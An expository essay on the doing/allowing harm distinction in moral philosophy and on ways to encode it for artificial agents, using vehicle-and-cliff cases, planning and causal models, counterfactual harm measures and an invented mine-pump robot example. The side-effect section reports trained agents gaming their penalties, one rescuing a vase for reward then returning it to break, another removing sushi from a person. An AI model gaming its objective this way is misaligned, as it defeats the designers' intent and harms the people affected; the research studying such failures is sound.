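# Doing harm and allowing harm: the main philosophical tests and how to encode them for an artificial agent

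## The distinction, the tools and an example to test them on

The doing/allowing distinction separates two ways a person's conduct can lead to harm. Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water does harm to him. Someone who sees the swimmer go under, has a life preserver within reach and leaves it on its hook allows harm to come to him. In both cases the swimmer drowns, and he would have lived had the other person behaved differently. Yet many people think the first person's conduct is much harder to justify. The doctrine of doing and allowing is the general claim that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it.

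The present debate began with an article on abortion, Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot observed that most of us allow strangers in distant countries to starve, and that although there is surely something wrong with us for doing so, nobody thinks it as bad as sending them poisoned food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes what would follow if there were no moral difference between doing and allowing harm. Active euthanasia should then be unobjectionable wherever passive euthanasia is, nobody should object to bombing civilians when that lowers total deaths, and our failure to prevent millions of children from dying of malnutrition and measles should cause an outcry.

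*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey by the philosopher Fiona Woollard, opens with a pair of cases. In the first, a mountain rescuer is driving two badly injured men, Alistair and Bryan, to hospital when she sees a third man, Charlie, stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops for Charlie, the other two will die. It seems at least permissible to drive on. In the second case, the boulder is blocking the road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it down onto Charlie. Pushing it seems impermissible, even though in both cases she would save two men and one would die.

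Defenders of the doctrine need to explain where the line between doing and allowing runs and why it matters. They need the first explanation before the second, because nobody can judge whether a difference matters without knowing what it is. An engineer would need the first explanation too. One of the constitutions (written sets of principles) printed in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), an AI paper, has an article to the effect that causing harm is morally weightier than allowing it to occur. An artificial agent can do little with such an article without a procedure for telling the two apart. The same gap appears in Isaac Asimov's older rule that his fictional robots must not harm humanity or, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) asks whether the second clause covers causing harm by inaction or simply failing to provide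 a benefit.

### An agent, a time and an upshot

A classification needs three inputs: an agent, a time at which the agent could have behaved in more than one way, and an upshot, the outcome whose connection with the agent's conduct is in question. The upshot has to be specific. An agent might have been able to prevent the swimmer's death this afternoon, but no one could have prevented the swimmer from ever dying.

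The verdict then applies to the conduct and the upshot together. By keeping her foot on the accelerator, the rescuer who drives past Charlie saves two men, allows Charlie's death and perhaps kills a beetle on the road. We can't say whether her driving was "a doing" or "an allowing" until we name an upshot.

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who worked on the distinction from the 1960s to the 1990s, starts from the idea that conduct is relevant to an outcome when the outcome depended on it. In *Negation and Abstention*, he imagines that a tree fell and that whether it fell depended on how you acted. You may have felled it, or you may have let it fall. This condition is nearly right, but it misses some cases. An assassin who shoots a man does harm to him even if a second assassin would otherwise have shot him at the same moment, so that nothing the first one did could have saved him. Woollard's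 survey concludes that it is a mistake to assume that whoever does or allows a harm must have made the difference to whether it happened. This exception will cause trouble for several tests, but in ordinary cases the outcomes an agent brings about or allows are those the agent could have prevented.

*Morality and Consequences* (Bennett 1980) sets four requirements for a good test. The two classes must not overlap. Together they must cover every case in which a person's conduct makes him to some degree responsible for a state of affairs, setting aside excuses such as ignorance. The test must contain no moral terms, because sorting cases with them would already answer the moral question. And it must rest on something clear and objective, not on raw intuitions about words.

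Bennett argued that the everyday contrast between killing and letting die fails all four. People describe pulling the plug on a dying patient's life support as letting him die, although it is also a killing. A person who hires a murderer has not killed anyone, and a person who had no idea that harm was coming has not "let" it come, so both fall outside the contrast. Whether I killed a neglected houseplant or let it die seems to depend on whether watering it was my job, which is a moral fact. Bennett also could find nothing in the objective world that matched the picture of the patient's death straining to happen and an obstacle holding it back.

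These requirements appeal to anyone who wants to program the test, but the ban on moral terms is contentious. Some later accounts depend on whom a safety net or a respirator belongs to, and it is hard to explain belonging without mentioning rights. Bennett wanted to keep rights out of the foundations of moral philosophy and admitted that this was unfashionable.

### Push, Stayback and Kick

Bennett's own test cases have no victims, which helps keep moral indignation from influencing how we classify them. In each, a vehicle starts on ground that slopes down to a cliff top and ends up smashed at the bottom of the cliff.

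- *Push*: the vehicle is at rest on the slope with its brakes off. Agent gives it a shove that sends it over the edge.
- *Stayback*: the vehicle is already rolling. Agent could put a rock in its way that would stop it, and does not.
- *Kick*: the vehicle is already rolling, and there is a rock in its path that would stop it. Agent kicks the rock away.

Everyone agrees that Agent does the damage in Push and allows it in Stayback, so any test of the distinction must classify both cases correctly.

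There is no such agreement about Kick. Bennett thought it obviously belongs with Push, because Agent makes a particular movement without which the vehicle would have come to rest. He granted that it is perfectly normal English to say that Agent, by kicking the rock away, allows the vehicle to roll on. In his 1980 lectures he had gone further, reporting that most people would say the kicker "lets" the vehicle go, and he counted this as a fault in the word "let". Those who disagree with Bennett can reply that Agent gave the vehicle none of its motion. It was already rolling towards the cliff, and he removed the rock in its way. Foot had already distinguished two kinds of allowing, one of which, enabling, is the removal of an obstacle. Others have since argued that some removals are doings and others are allowings, or that such cases are neither.

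### Neighbours of the distinction

The act/omission distinction depends on whether an upshot came about because of something the agent did or something the agent did not do. In Push and Stayback, it gives the same answers as the doing/allowing distinction, but Foot denied that the two always match. She wrote that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance will generally spoil it, not merely allow it to be spoiled, even though he does so by being absent.

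The standard example in the other direction, of allowing harm by acting, comes from Bennett. A village in southern Africa needs money for a well. My accountant, who has authority to sign for me, has misunderstood and is about to send the village a tenth of my income. I find out and phone to tell him not to. I have acted, but this looks like another way of not giving money away. Woollard counts cancelling a regular payment to a charity as allowing by acting, along with ducking out of the way of a missile that then hits somebody else. Bennett himself disagreed with the use others make of his story. His own test, which counts the ways the agent could have moved, puts the phone call on the same side as Push.

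So it is an open question whether the two distinctions ever classify a case differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the status of both examples as disputed. This is a reason to keep two names, because if "doing" simply meant "acting", that definition would make Kick a doing and settle the dispute about it.

Bennett noted that in proper English a person can omit only what he ought, on the face of it, to have done, so calling something an omission implies a moral judgement. A person can also be active while omitting to do something. In Stayback, Agent may be making a daisy chain while the vehicle rolls past him. Even "it happened because of something he didn't do" is wrong if taken literally, because the thing Agent didn't do was interpose the rock, and the crash did not happen because of his interposing it. Bennett preferred to say that the crash happened because of a negative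 fact about Agent's behaviour, the fact that he did not interpose the rock.

The difference between doing and allowing harm is also separate from intention. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed him unintentionally, while a guardian may deliberately let a child drown to inherit the child's fortune. Foot insisted on this point because she thought the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm that a person aims at as worse than harm that he merely foresees, got its strength from the difference between doing and allowing.

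Not killing people is also usually easier than saving them, but the distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't depend on effort. Saving someone can be as easy as throwing a life preserver, and not killing can be hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person whose light vehicle has lost its brakes and who must cling to a tree to keep it from running into a pedestrian. The distinction doesn't depend on certainty either. A poisoner has killed her victim even if the doses had a one-in-five chance of failing, while the only person able to water a plant allows its death by doing nothing, even though the death is then certain.

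Doing harm is not the same as acting wrongly. Parents who let their children starve behave appallingly even though they only allow the harm, and killing in self-defence can be acceptable even though it is doing harm. Defining "doing" as wrongful would also make the doctrine of doing and allowing true by definition, and so of no interest.

### Two ways to write a case down

A planning model describes the world as a set of states and gives the agent a set of actions, each with effects that turn one state into another. Add a starting state and a goal, and a planner can search for a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a state where the goal holds. Most models include a no-op, an action that stands for doing nothing. For present purposes the world must also be able to change by itself. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) introduces the planning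 language PDDL+ for this reason: the continuous actions of its predecessor allowed no change without direct action by the agent, whereas PDDL+ adds processes and events that the world can set off. In that older style, Stayback's vehicle could not roll unless Agent rolled it. A small model of Push needs three facts, each either true (1) or false (0):

```
start:   rolling = 0, blocked = 0, smashed = 0
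push:    rolling becomes 1
no-op:   nothing changes
event (after the agent's action):
         if rolling = 1 and blocked = 0, smashed becomes 1
```

If Agent chooses push, the event fires and the vehicle is in pieces; if he chooses the no-op, the vehicle stays where it was. Stayback starts with rolling = 1 and replaces push with an action that sets blocked to 1. Kick starts with both rolling and blocked at 1 and has an action that sets blocked to 0.

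Doing nothing could mean standing still, being asleep or carrying on with whatever was under way, so a modeller who includes a no-op has to pick one. The same problem arises in measuring how much harm an action does, and *Counterfactual harm* compares the action with a specified default action or policy rather than with a world where the agent takes no action.

A structural causal model, the framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, leaves out the menu of actions and records what depends on what. It consists of variables and, for each variable that the model explains, an equation that fixes its value from the values of others. Let *P* stand for Agent's pushing, *R* for the vehicle's rolling, *B* for a rock's blocking its path and *S* for its being smashed. Push is then the pair of equations

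*R* = *P*
*S* = *R* and not *B*

with *P* = 1 and *B* = 0, from which it follows that *R* = 1 and *S* = 1. To find out what the push contributed, one intervenes: one throws away whatever normally determines *P*, sets *P* to 0 by hand and recalculates. Now *R* = 0 and *S* = 0. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) uses interventions of this kind, which override a variable's equation, to define a but-for cause, roughly a factor without which the effect would not have occurred. Agent's push is a but-for cause of the crash.

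Agent's inactivity in Stayback is also a cause of the crash. Take *R* = 1 as given, let *I* stand for his interposing the rock, and write *B* = *I*. With *I* = 0 the vehicle crashes, and setting *I* to 1 saves it. The model treats the missing rock and the push alike, as do most philosophical theories of causation, on which my failure to water the plants causes their death. A rule against causing harm is therefore not the same as a rule against doing harm. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) formalises a do-no-harm principle for robots, under which a plan is permissible if it did not cause any of the bad facts that hold in its final state. Which plans this permits depends on what counts as a cause. If any dependence of the crash on Agent's choice counts, his plan is impermissible in Stayback as well as in Push.

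A planning model lists what the agent could have done instead, and a causal model traces how its conduct led to harm. There is some interest in combining them. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) treats the simplicity of structural equations as a limitation and defines causes inside a logic of actions and their effects.

### The pump case

The tests' results differ most in cases where the agent is already helping, and none of the vehicle stories include such an agent. The following example is invented so that every test can be applied to the same facts.

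A worker lies trapped at the bottom of a mine shaft. Floodwater is coming in, or soon will be, and a rescue crew is on its way. The worker lives if a pump keeps the water down until the crew arrives, but drowns if there is no working pump for even one time step while the water is coming in. The drowning is the upshot. A robot at the top of the shaft had no part in the flood, and nobody else can help. At each step, the robot has 20 possible actions, including a no-op in which its motors do nothing.

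- Version A: the pump is the robot's own and runs only while the robot works it. Working the pump is one of the 20 actions. The robot has been choosing it at every step, and now it stops.
- Version B: the robot installed its own pump, which now runs by itself. Switching it off is one of the 20 actions, and none of the others affects the pump. The robot switches it off.
- Version C: everything is as in version B, except that the pump the robot installed belongs to the worker.
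- Version D: the robot installed its own pump, which will start by itself when water reaches it. The shaft is still dry. The robot removes the pump, again with one action out of the 20, and the water arrives too soon for the robot to put it back.

In every version, the worker would have lived had the robot chosen differently, and the robot withdraws aid, meaning that it ends help it is giving or has put in place. The versions differ in whether the pump needs the robot's continued work, whose pump it is, and whether it has begun to hold the water back. These details vary because the philosopher Jeff McMahan, whose work on withdrawn aid has shaped much of the later discussion, thought that such details determine whether removing a barrier counts as doing or allowing harm. A barrier is something that stops, or would stop, a harm from reaching its victim.

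The robot has no motive in the story, because a motive would invite readers to judge its intention or the wrongness of its act, which are separate questions. The story also doesn't mention what the robot gives up by pumping, or any promise to the worker. Version D is the closest to Kick, where the vehicle has not yet reached the rock. Version D adds that the agent who removes the barrier also put it there.

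## Comparing the outcome with what a passive agent would have left

If Agent had been asleep in the grass, the vehicle in Push would have stayed where it was, but the vehicle in Stayback would still have gone over the cliff. The simplest test of the distinction generalises this contrast by removing the agent and letting everything else run. If the upshot still occurs, the agent allowed it; otherwise, the agent did it. Philosophers call this a counterfactual or modal test because the answer depends on what would have happened as well as on what did.

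The test gives the right answer for Push and Stayback. It groups Kick with Push, because the rock would have stopped the vehicle if Agent had stayed asleep. The difficulty is that philosophers have interpreted the instruction to remove the agent from the scenario in several ways.

### Ways to take an agent out of the story

The most drastic version of this test compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never existed. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, who examined and rejected a series of these tests in 1989, gave a counterexample. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now king, for food. The elder brother refuses, and the younger starves. If the elder had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test classifies the elder as doing harm. Yet he clearly only allowed it. His existence had affected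 his brother's life long before the refusal, and the test attributes all of those effects to the refusal.

A natural repair is to suppose only that the agent was absent at the time. If the king had been away from the palace, his brother would still have starved, so the king counts as allowing the death. In 2002, Frances Howard-Snyder gave a counterexample to both readings. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a man to death. Had Franz stayed at home with a sore throat, or never been born, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. Both readings therefore imply that Franz merely allowed the death.

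Bennett found a different problem with using the agent's absence as the baseline, which is that other people may react to that absence. Suppose the fool who set the vehicle rolling in Stayback did so only because he saw Agent standing there. Without Agent, the vehicle never moves, so the test wrongly implies that Agent did the damage by leaving the rock where it was. The test was meant to remove only Agent's choices, but it also removes his physical presence.

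The comparison in Alan Donagan's *The Theory of Morality* (1977) removes only the agent's choices. She is still present, and her body and mind go on changing according to the laws of nature, but she has no power to act. Whatever would still have happened belongs to the course of nature, and she allows it if she could have prevented it. Bennett illustrates the idea with three ways a woman's head might move. If a brick hits it, her agency plays no part. If she nods, her agency changes the course of nature. If she feels a sneeze coming that she could suppress and decides to let it happen, she uses her agency but leaves the course of nature as it was.

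Bennett also corrected a slip by Donagan, who sometimes wrote as if people allow only what happens while they abstain from intervening. Hardly anyone abstains completely. In Stayback, Agent is making a daisy chain, which intervenes in the course of nature but doesn't affect the vehicle. The test should therefore compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had abstained, whatever the agent actually did.

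Bennett offers a counterexample to this version. An alarm will sound if Henry presses a button, which takes a fairly specific movement. Henry feels a barely controllable muscle spasm coming on that would jerk his hand into the button, but he holds it back and the alarm stays silent. If he had been passive, the alarm would have sounded, so on Donagan's test he makes it stay silent. Intuitively, he has only refrained from setting it off.

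| What we suppose about the agent | King refuses food | Franz tortures | Henry keeps the alarm silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never existed | doing | allowing | allowing |
| Absent at the time | allowing | allowing | allowing |
| Present but inert | allowing | allowing | doing |
| Intuitive answer | allowing | doing | allowing |

Henry's case is less damaging than Franz's. Someone who struggles to keep his arm down does seem to be doing something, and Bennett himself relied on a similar thought elsewhere. Bennett concluded that people confidently apply the word "allow" only when Donagan's test and his own counting test agree, and that ordinary usage gives no clear guidance when they disagree. To make them disagree, he had to use twitches and spasms, because he needed a fairly specific movement that would occur without any decision. Such movements are rare in people but may be common in robots,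 since a low-level controller can move an arm without a fresh decision from the planner above it.

Donagan's test gets the Franz case right, but Bennett's tidied version does not. Donagan's course of nature excludes everyone's agency between the conduct and the upshot, including Hans's. Nobody tortures the prisoner in that world, so Franz did it. But the test also implies that if you start a fire that I could have stopped, I neither started it nor allowed it to start. Bennett thought Donagan had confused whether the upshot depended on my intervening with whether it came about through someone else's agency. Anyone who builds the test has to decide whether other agents keep acting in the imagined world, and either choice gives the wrong answer in one of these cases.

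Kagan also considered dropping the idea of passivity and comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had not reacted as he did. The distinction between doing and allowing harm then disappears. If I watch Maude drown, she would have lived had I not refused to save her, so by this test I did the harm. A test of this kind needs one privileged alternative, a passive baseline, to compare with.

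### "I had nothing to do with it"

The passive baseline can seem to explain why doing harm is worse than allowing it. If something bad happens in a world where I don't exist or can't act, I am not responsible for it. If I am then added to that world, able to act, and nothing else changes, the same bad thing happens, so I still seem to have contributed nothing to it.

Bennett thought this was a confusion. In his view, an outcome implies nothing about the morality of my behaviour if my agency played no part in bringing it about. But if I could have prevented the outcome, it is a consequence of how I used my agency, even if it would also have occurred without me. He thought only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I didn't" seem significantly like "I had nothing to do with it".

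The argument attacks one reason for caring about the classification, not the classification itself. Bennett allowed that there might be other reasons, but thought that those who believed in them owed us an account. He considered whether the passive option might matter because it always demands little of the person. Slumping and doing nothing is physically easy, but it can be painful or morally repugnant, and it can wreck whatever the person is in the middle of doing. Bennett inferred that Donagan had little faith in the test's moral weight because Donagan did not use it later in the same book, when defending moral absolutism against an attack by Bennett.

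### Deleting actions from a plan

Bennett noticed that Donagan's test has a formal advantage, which is that it requires knowing the outcome of only one alternative, abstaining. A programmer with a simulator and a no-op action can therefore apply it with one extra run. The same comparison appears in at least three lines of engineering work, on checking plans, measuring harm and limiting side effects.

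Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, wrote a do-no-harm rule for planners. Their model has a no-op, written ε, and exogenous actions, events that fire at set times if their preconditions hold. A function *u* gives each fact a value, and a fact *f* is bad if *u*(*f*) < 0. Then:

*a plan π is permissible if and only if every bad fact that holds at the end of π also holds at the end of every plan π′ that results from replacing some of π's actions with ε.*

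If a deletion makes a later action impossible, the simulation skips that action and carries on. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that sends it towards one. The plan "pull" ends with one man dead. He lives if the pull is replaced with ε, so the plan is impermissible. Doing nothing ends with five dead, but it passes because an empty plan has no actions to delete and so always passes.

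The rule checks every subset of the actions to catch plans that remove a harm and then bring it back. Suppose a bad fact holds at the start, the agent's first action removes it and the second restores it. The outcome is no worse than if the agent had done nothing, but deleting only the second action would get rid of the harm, so the plan fails. Lindner and colleagues contrast their rule with an older one by Weld and Etzioni (1994), which would pass this plan because it accepts a harm in the final state if that harm already held in the initial state.

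Checking every combination of deletions can take a lot of computation, since a plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰ variants, a little over a million. Lindner and colleagues proved that the check is co-NP-complete. This means roughly that a violation is easy to confirm once someone points to the bad fact and the right deletions, but no efficient general method is known for showing that there is no violation. Their proof turns a logical formula into a plan in which each variable has an action that makes it true, so choosing which actions to delete assigns a truth value to every variable.

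They also formalised a stricter principle after Asimov's first law, on which a plan is impermissible if any other available plan would have avoided one of its bad facts. This principle puts Kagan's last refinement into a planning language and likewise rules out both letting Maude drown and drowning her. It also makes every plan in the trolley problem impermissible.

The do-no-harm rule also has the Franz problem. We can model Franz's torture as an action at the first step, and Hans as an exogenous action that occurs at the next step if the prisoner is still unharmed. If Franz's action is deleted, Hans's occurs. The prisoner is dead at the end of every variant, so the rule permits Franz's plan. The rule also depends only on the final state, so an agent may injure someone as long as it heals him before the plan ends. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding facts that become true when harm occurs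 and stay true forever.

Explicit moral rules of this sort seem uncommon. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviews 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science and lists only one application under "do no harm", the work of Lindner and colleagues.

### Choosing a default action

The measure that Richens, Beard and Thompson propose in *Counterfactual harm* uses the same comparison with probabilities added. An agent took action *a* in circumstances *x*, and outcome *y* followed. Let *ā* be the default action and *U* the utility of the person affected. For discrete outcomes, the harm is

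*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y* would have been *y*\* under *ā*, given *a*, *x* and *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

with the sum running over the possible outcomes *y*\*. The maximum discards cases in which the person would have been no better off under the default. Those count towards a separate measure of benefit.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80 patients in 100 survive. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because the 20 who die would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20, of whom 10 would have lived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Its expected benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for treatment 1, so both have a net benefit of 0.3.

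An agent can then maximise *U* − *λh*, where *λ* is the extra weight given to harm. With any *λ* above zero, it prefers treatment 1. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a zero dose as the default, raising *λ* from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A somewhat lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing 2% of the effect on symptoms.

This formula is close to a numerical version of the doctrine of doing and allowing. The mountain rescuer shows this if each person's harm is counted separately and the default is that she does nothing and nobody reaches hospital. If the boulder is rolling towards Charlie and she drives on, two people live, and Charlie would have died under the default too, so the score is 2. Stopping for him scores 1. If the boulder is blocking the road, pushing it onto Charlie also saves two, but he would have lived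 under the default, so the score is 2 − *λ*, against 1 for leaving the boulder alone. With any *λ* above 1, driving on scores higher in the first case and leaving the boulder scores higher in the second. The formula also avoids Bennett's muddle, since a death that the agent merely allowed still lowers *U*, though without the extra penalty.

Whether an act counts as harm now depends on the default, and *Counterfactual harm* gives no general method for choosing it. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, and she is a friend with no duty to do so, the natural default is not giving them, and the harm is zero. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has paid for them, the default is handing them over, and she harms him. Likewise, a bystander who leaves a patient untreated does no harm, while a doctor whose guidelines require the treatment does. In both pairs the agent's physical behaviour can be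 the same, and only the obligation differs. Choosing the default by obligation breaks Bennett's requirement that a test contain no moral terms. Always using "no action" as the default meets the requirement, but implies that the clerk harmed nobody.

Medical ethics raises the same difficulty. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) disputes reading "first, do no harm" as a ban on counterfactual harm. A standard work on medical ethics ties the principle to providing a due standard of care, and if that is right, a comparison with no treatment can't capture it. The paper also points out that counterfactual harm depends on at least one outcome that nobody can observe, since no patient is both treated and untreated.

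*Counterfactual harm* addresses the problem of Franz and Hans with a similar case, in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs and Eve would otherwise have robbed him a moment later. If the default is that Alice doesn't rob him, Eve does, so Bob loses the clubs anyway and the harm is zero. But the modeller can instead measure harm along selected causal paths, changing Alice's behaviour while holding Eve's at what it actually was, no robbery. Bob then keeps his clubs in the comparison, so Alice has harmed him. Holding Hans's behaviour fixed in the same way counts Franz as having done harm, and resembles Donagan's exclusion of other people's agency.

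Unfortunately the modeller has to know when to do this. In one of the paper's stories, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In another, she shoots him painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death and Alice can't stop her. The two stories have the same causal model. The paper holds Eve still in the first, so that Alice harms Bob, and lets her act in the second, so that Alice doesn't. That matches intuition, but the intuition came first. (A rival definition drops the default action and relies on actual causation, with its own counterexamples.)

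### Rescuing a vase and putting it back

Designers of learning agents meet the choice of baseline when they try to limit side effects. An agent that earns reward only for crossing a room has no reason to avoid the vase in its way. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the world, and the penalty needs a state to compare with. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, separated this choice from the question of how to measure the size of a change, and compared three baselines:

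- the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began;
- *inaction*, the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning;
- *stepwise inaction*, the world as it would be if the agent had behaved as it did until the previous step and then done nothing.

They tried these in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it, while the agent has to reach a goal elsewhere. When the baseline was the starting state, eating the sushi counted as a change, so the agent took the dish off the belt to prevent it. This penalty doesn't distinguish doing harm from allowing it, so it penalizes Stayback as much as Push. It also gives an agent reason to stop other people from doing ordinary irreversible things.

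The other conveyor-belt experiment exposed the fault in the inaction baseline. A vase is moving towards the end of the belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent trained with a penalty for such departures lifted the vase off, earned the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. The researchers called this offsetting. Agents with the stepwise baseline rescued the vase and left it alone, and they didn't interfere with the sushi either. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) reports the same pattern with a different measure of change, based on how well the agent could still pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The agent offset its rescue when the baseline was inaction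 from the start, but not when the baseline was stepwise.

The stepwise baseline works because it is recalculated from the current state at each step. Once the vase is on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there intact, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it alone, and returning it to the belt counts as a new change. In Donagan's terms, the designer applies the test again at each moment and treats the results of the agent's earlier interventions as part of the course of nature.

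Delayed effects are harder to detect. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and it falls and breaks three steps later. One step after the agent places it, the vase is still whole, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. When the vase breaks, the stepwise baseline starts from a world in which it is already on the belt, so it breaks there too. A penalty based only on whether the vase is whole therefore never applies. Krakovna and colleagues propose an inaction rollout, which simulates a run of no-ops from both the actual state and the baseline state and compares the results. The comparison then shows the breakage as soon as the agent places the vase.

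Rollouts need a model good enough to predict what the world will do if left alone. They also leave the agent with no reason to undo its own damage. Once the agent has put the vase on the belt, it has already been penalized for the coming breakage. If it then takes the vase off, it departs from the new baseline, in which the vase breaks, and may be penalized a second time. The stepwise baseline therefore discourages offsetting both when it would perversely undo a rescue and when it would rightly undo the agent's own damage.

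Later work still compares outcomes with a passive baseline, but makes the comparison differently. Krakovna and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, rewarded agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and found that this too could lead them to interfere with events around them. They therefore counted only the tasks that would still have been achievable under a baseline policy such as doing nothing. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, pair a causal model of what happened with a twin showing what would have happened had the agent not intervened, and let the agent's action depend on an outcome in the twin. For example, somebody turns on the heater because the room would otherwise be cold. They want to detect agents and discover their intentions, not to classify harms.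 They also state an assumption that people using passive baselines often leave unstated, that background conditions such as the weather stay much the same while the agent acts. Where these conditions change too fast, they say, one needs a model with explicit time steps.

### Verdicts on the pump

The pump case is of that kind, because the water may arrive after the robot has acted. In each version, the starting state is the worker alive in the shaft before the robot has done anything, and we compare only whether he drowns.

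| Baseline | A: stops pumping | B: switches off its own pump | C: switches off the worker's pump | D: removes its pump before the water comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot never existed | allowing | allowing | allowing | allowing |
| Inaction from the start | allowing | allowing | allowing | allowing |
| Robot inert from the moment of withdrawal | allowing | doing | doing | doing |
| Stepwise inaction, next state only | allowing | doing | doing | not registered |
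| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | allowing | doing | doing | doing |
| Starting state | doing | doing | doing | doing |

The first two rows agree because the worker would have drowned if the robot had never come or never helped. They also recreate the vase experiment, with the worker in place of the vase. If we reward a robot for starting the pump in version B but penalise it for departing from what would have happened had it done nothing from the start, the worker's survival counts as a departure until the robot switches the pump off.

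When the comparison starts at the moment of withdrawal, the verdict in versions B and C changes to doing harm, because an inert robot would leave the self-running pump on. The do-no-harm rule of Lindner and colleagues matches this row. It forbids the plan in version B because deleting the switching-off keeps the worker alive, even though deleting the installation as well would have left him to drown. It permits the plan in version A because the no-op doesn't pump, so no deletion saves him.

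The verdict on version A depends on the no-op, which section 1 defined as the robot's motors doing nothing. Bennett described abstention as leaving the world to run as it would if one had been "asleep or on autopilot". For a person, the two usually have the same result, but they differ for a robot whose pumping is a routine that repeats until the planner cancels it. If the robot is asleep, with its motors off, it stops pumping and the worker drowns. If it is on autopilot, it keeps pumping, so cancelling the routine counts as a doing. The water, the worker and the movements of the robot's arm can be the same under both descriptions.

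In version D, the worker is still alive one step after the robot removes the pump, just as he would have been if the robot had done nothing. When the water comes, the baseline already lacks a pump. A penalty on lost options might register the removal at once, since the robot can no longer save him, but a check on the worker's condition needs the rollout to detect the harm.

Ownership makes no difference anywhere in the table, and it can affect the harm only through the choice of default action. Using the golf-club reasoning, a modeller might say that a robot with no duty to the worker may take back its own pump. If taking it back is the default in version B, the harm is zero. In version C the pump is the worker's, so the default is to leave it running, and the harm is the full value of his life. The two results differ because the modeller decided beforehand what the robot was entitled to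 do with each pump.

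## Counting the ways the agent could have moved

Bennett's own test needs no default action. It covers everything the agent could have done at the time, and compares how much of that would have led to the upshot with how much would not.

### The weakest fact that explains the crash

Bennett begins with the facts about the surroundings at the moment of choice, which he calls E. In Stayback, E includes the slope, the rolling vehicle and the position of the rock. These facts don't settle whether the vehicle crashes, because that also depends on what Agent does. Bennett therefore looks for a proposition A about Agent's conduct that, together with E, guarantees the crash.

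Bennett wants the weakest proposition about Agent's conduct that still guarantees the upshot. In Stayback, this is that Agent did not interpose the rock. "Agent smiled" does not guarantee the crash, since he could smile while shoving the rock into place. "Agent turned and walked away" does guarantee it, but is stronger than necessary, because the vehicle would also have crashed if he had stayed to watch. In Push, no fact about what Agent did not do is enough. He did not stand on his head or resign his job, but neither fact explains why a stationary vehicle began to roll. For that we need the fact that he pushed it hard enough to start it moving.

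On this analysis, Agent does the damage if the weakest sufficient fact about his conduct is positive, and allows it if that fact is negative. The fact must be the weakest one because walking away is a positive thing to do, so if any sufficient fact counted, we could classify Stayback either way.

We now need to say what makes a fact negative, and the word "not" is a poor guide. "He stayed at home" and "he did not go out" report the same fact. Bennett (1983), in *Positive and Negative Relevance*, imagined a language with a verb "to ose", meaning not to close. In that language, we could report that a crossing keeper left the gate open by saying that he osed it, without using "not".

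Bennett took up the idea, which he found in Kant and others, that a negative proposition is one that conveys very little. Kant remarked that calling the soul non-mortal only places it among the infinitely many things that remain once we take away the mortal ones. Nobody has a general way to measure how much a proposition conveys, so Bennett restricted the idea to propositions about how one agent moves at one time. The agent's behaviour space is the set of all the absolutely specific ways the agent could have moved at that time, including staying still. We can draw it as a square in which each point is one of those ways. The proposition "Agent walks fairly slowly northwards" corresponds to the region of the square containing all the points that would make it true.

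For any upshot that depended on how the agent moved, a line runs through the square between the movements that would have led to it and those that would not. The weakest sufficient proposition is simply that the agent moved in one of the ways on the upshot's side of the line. So to find out whether that proposition is negative, we compare the two sides:

1. Fix the agent, the time, the upshot and the facts E about the surroundings.
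2. For each way the agent could have moved, work out whether the upshot would have followed, given E.
3. Put the movements that would have led to the upshot in one region and the rest in another.
4. If the upshot's region is a tiny part of the space, the agent did it. If it is nearly the whole space, the agent allowed it. If neither region is much the larger, the test has no answer.

### Near misses

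It seems obvious that few of Agent's possible movements in Stayback would have saved the vehicle, but Bennett also argues for it. A few dozen descriptions, each of a fairly specific kind of kick or push, would cover nearly all the ways of getting the rock into the vehicle's path. Bennett pairs each of these with an "echo", a very similar movement that fails to move the rock. The echo of a kick with the left foot might be the same kick at a slightly different angle, so that the foot misses. An onlooker would think Agent was trying to move the rock into the vehicle's path and failing.

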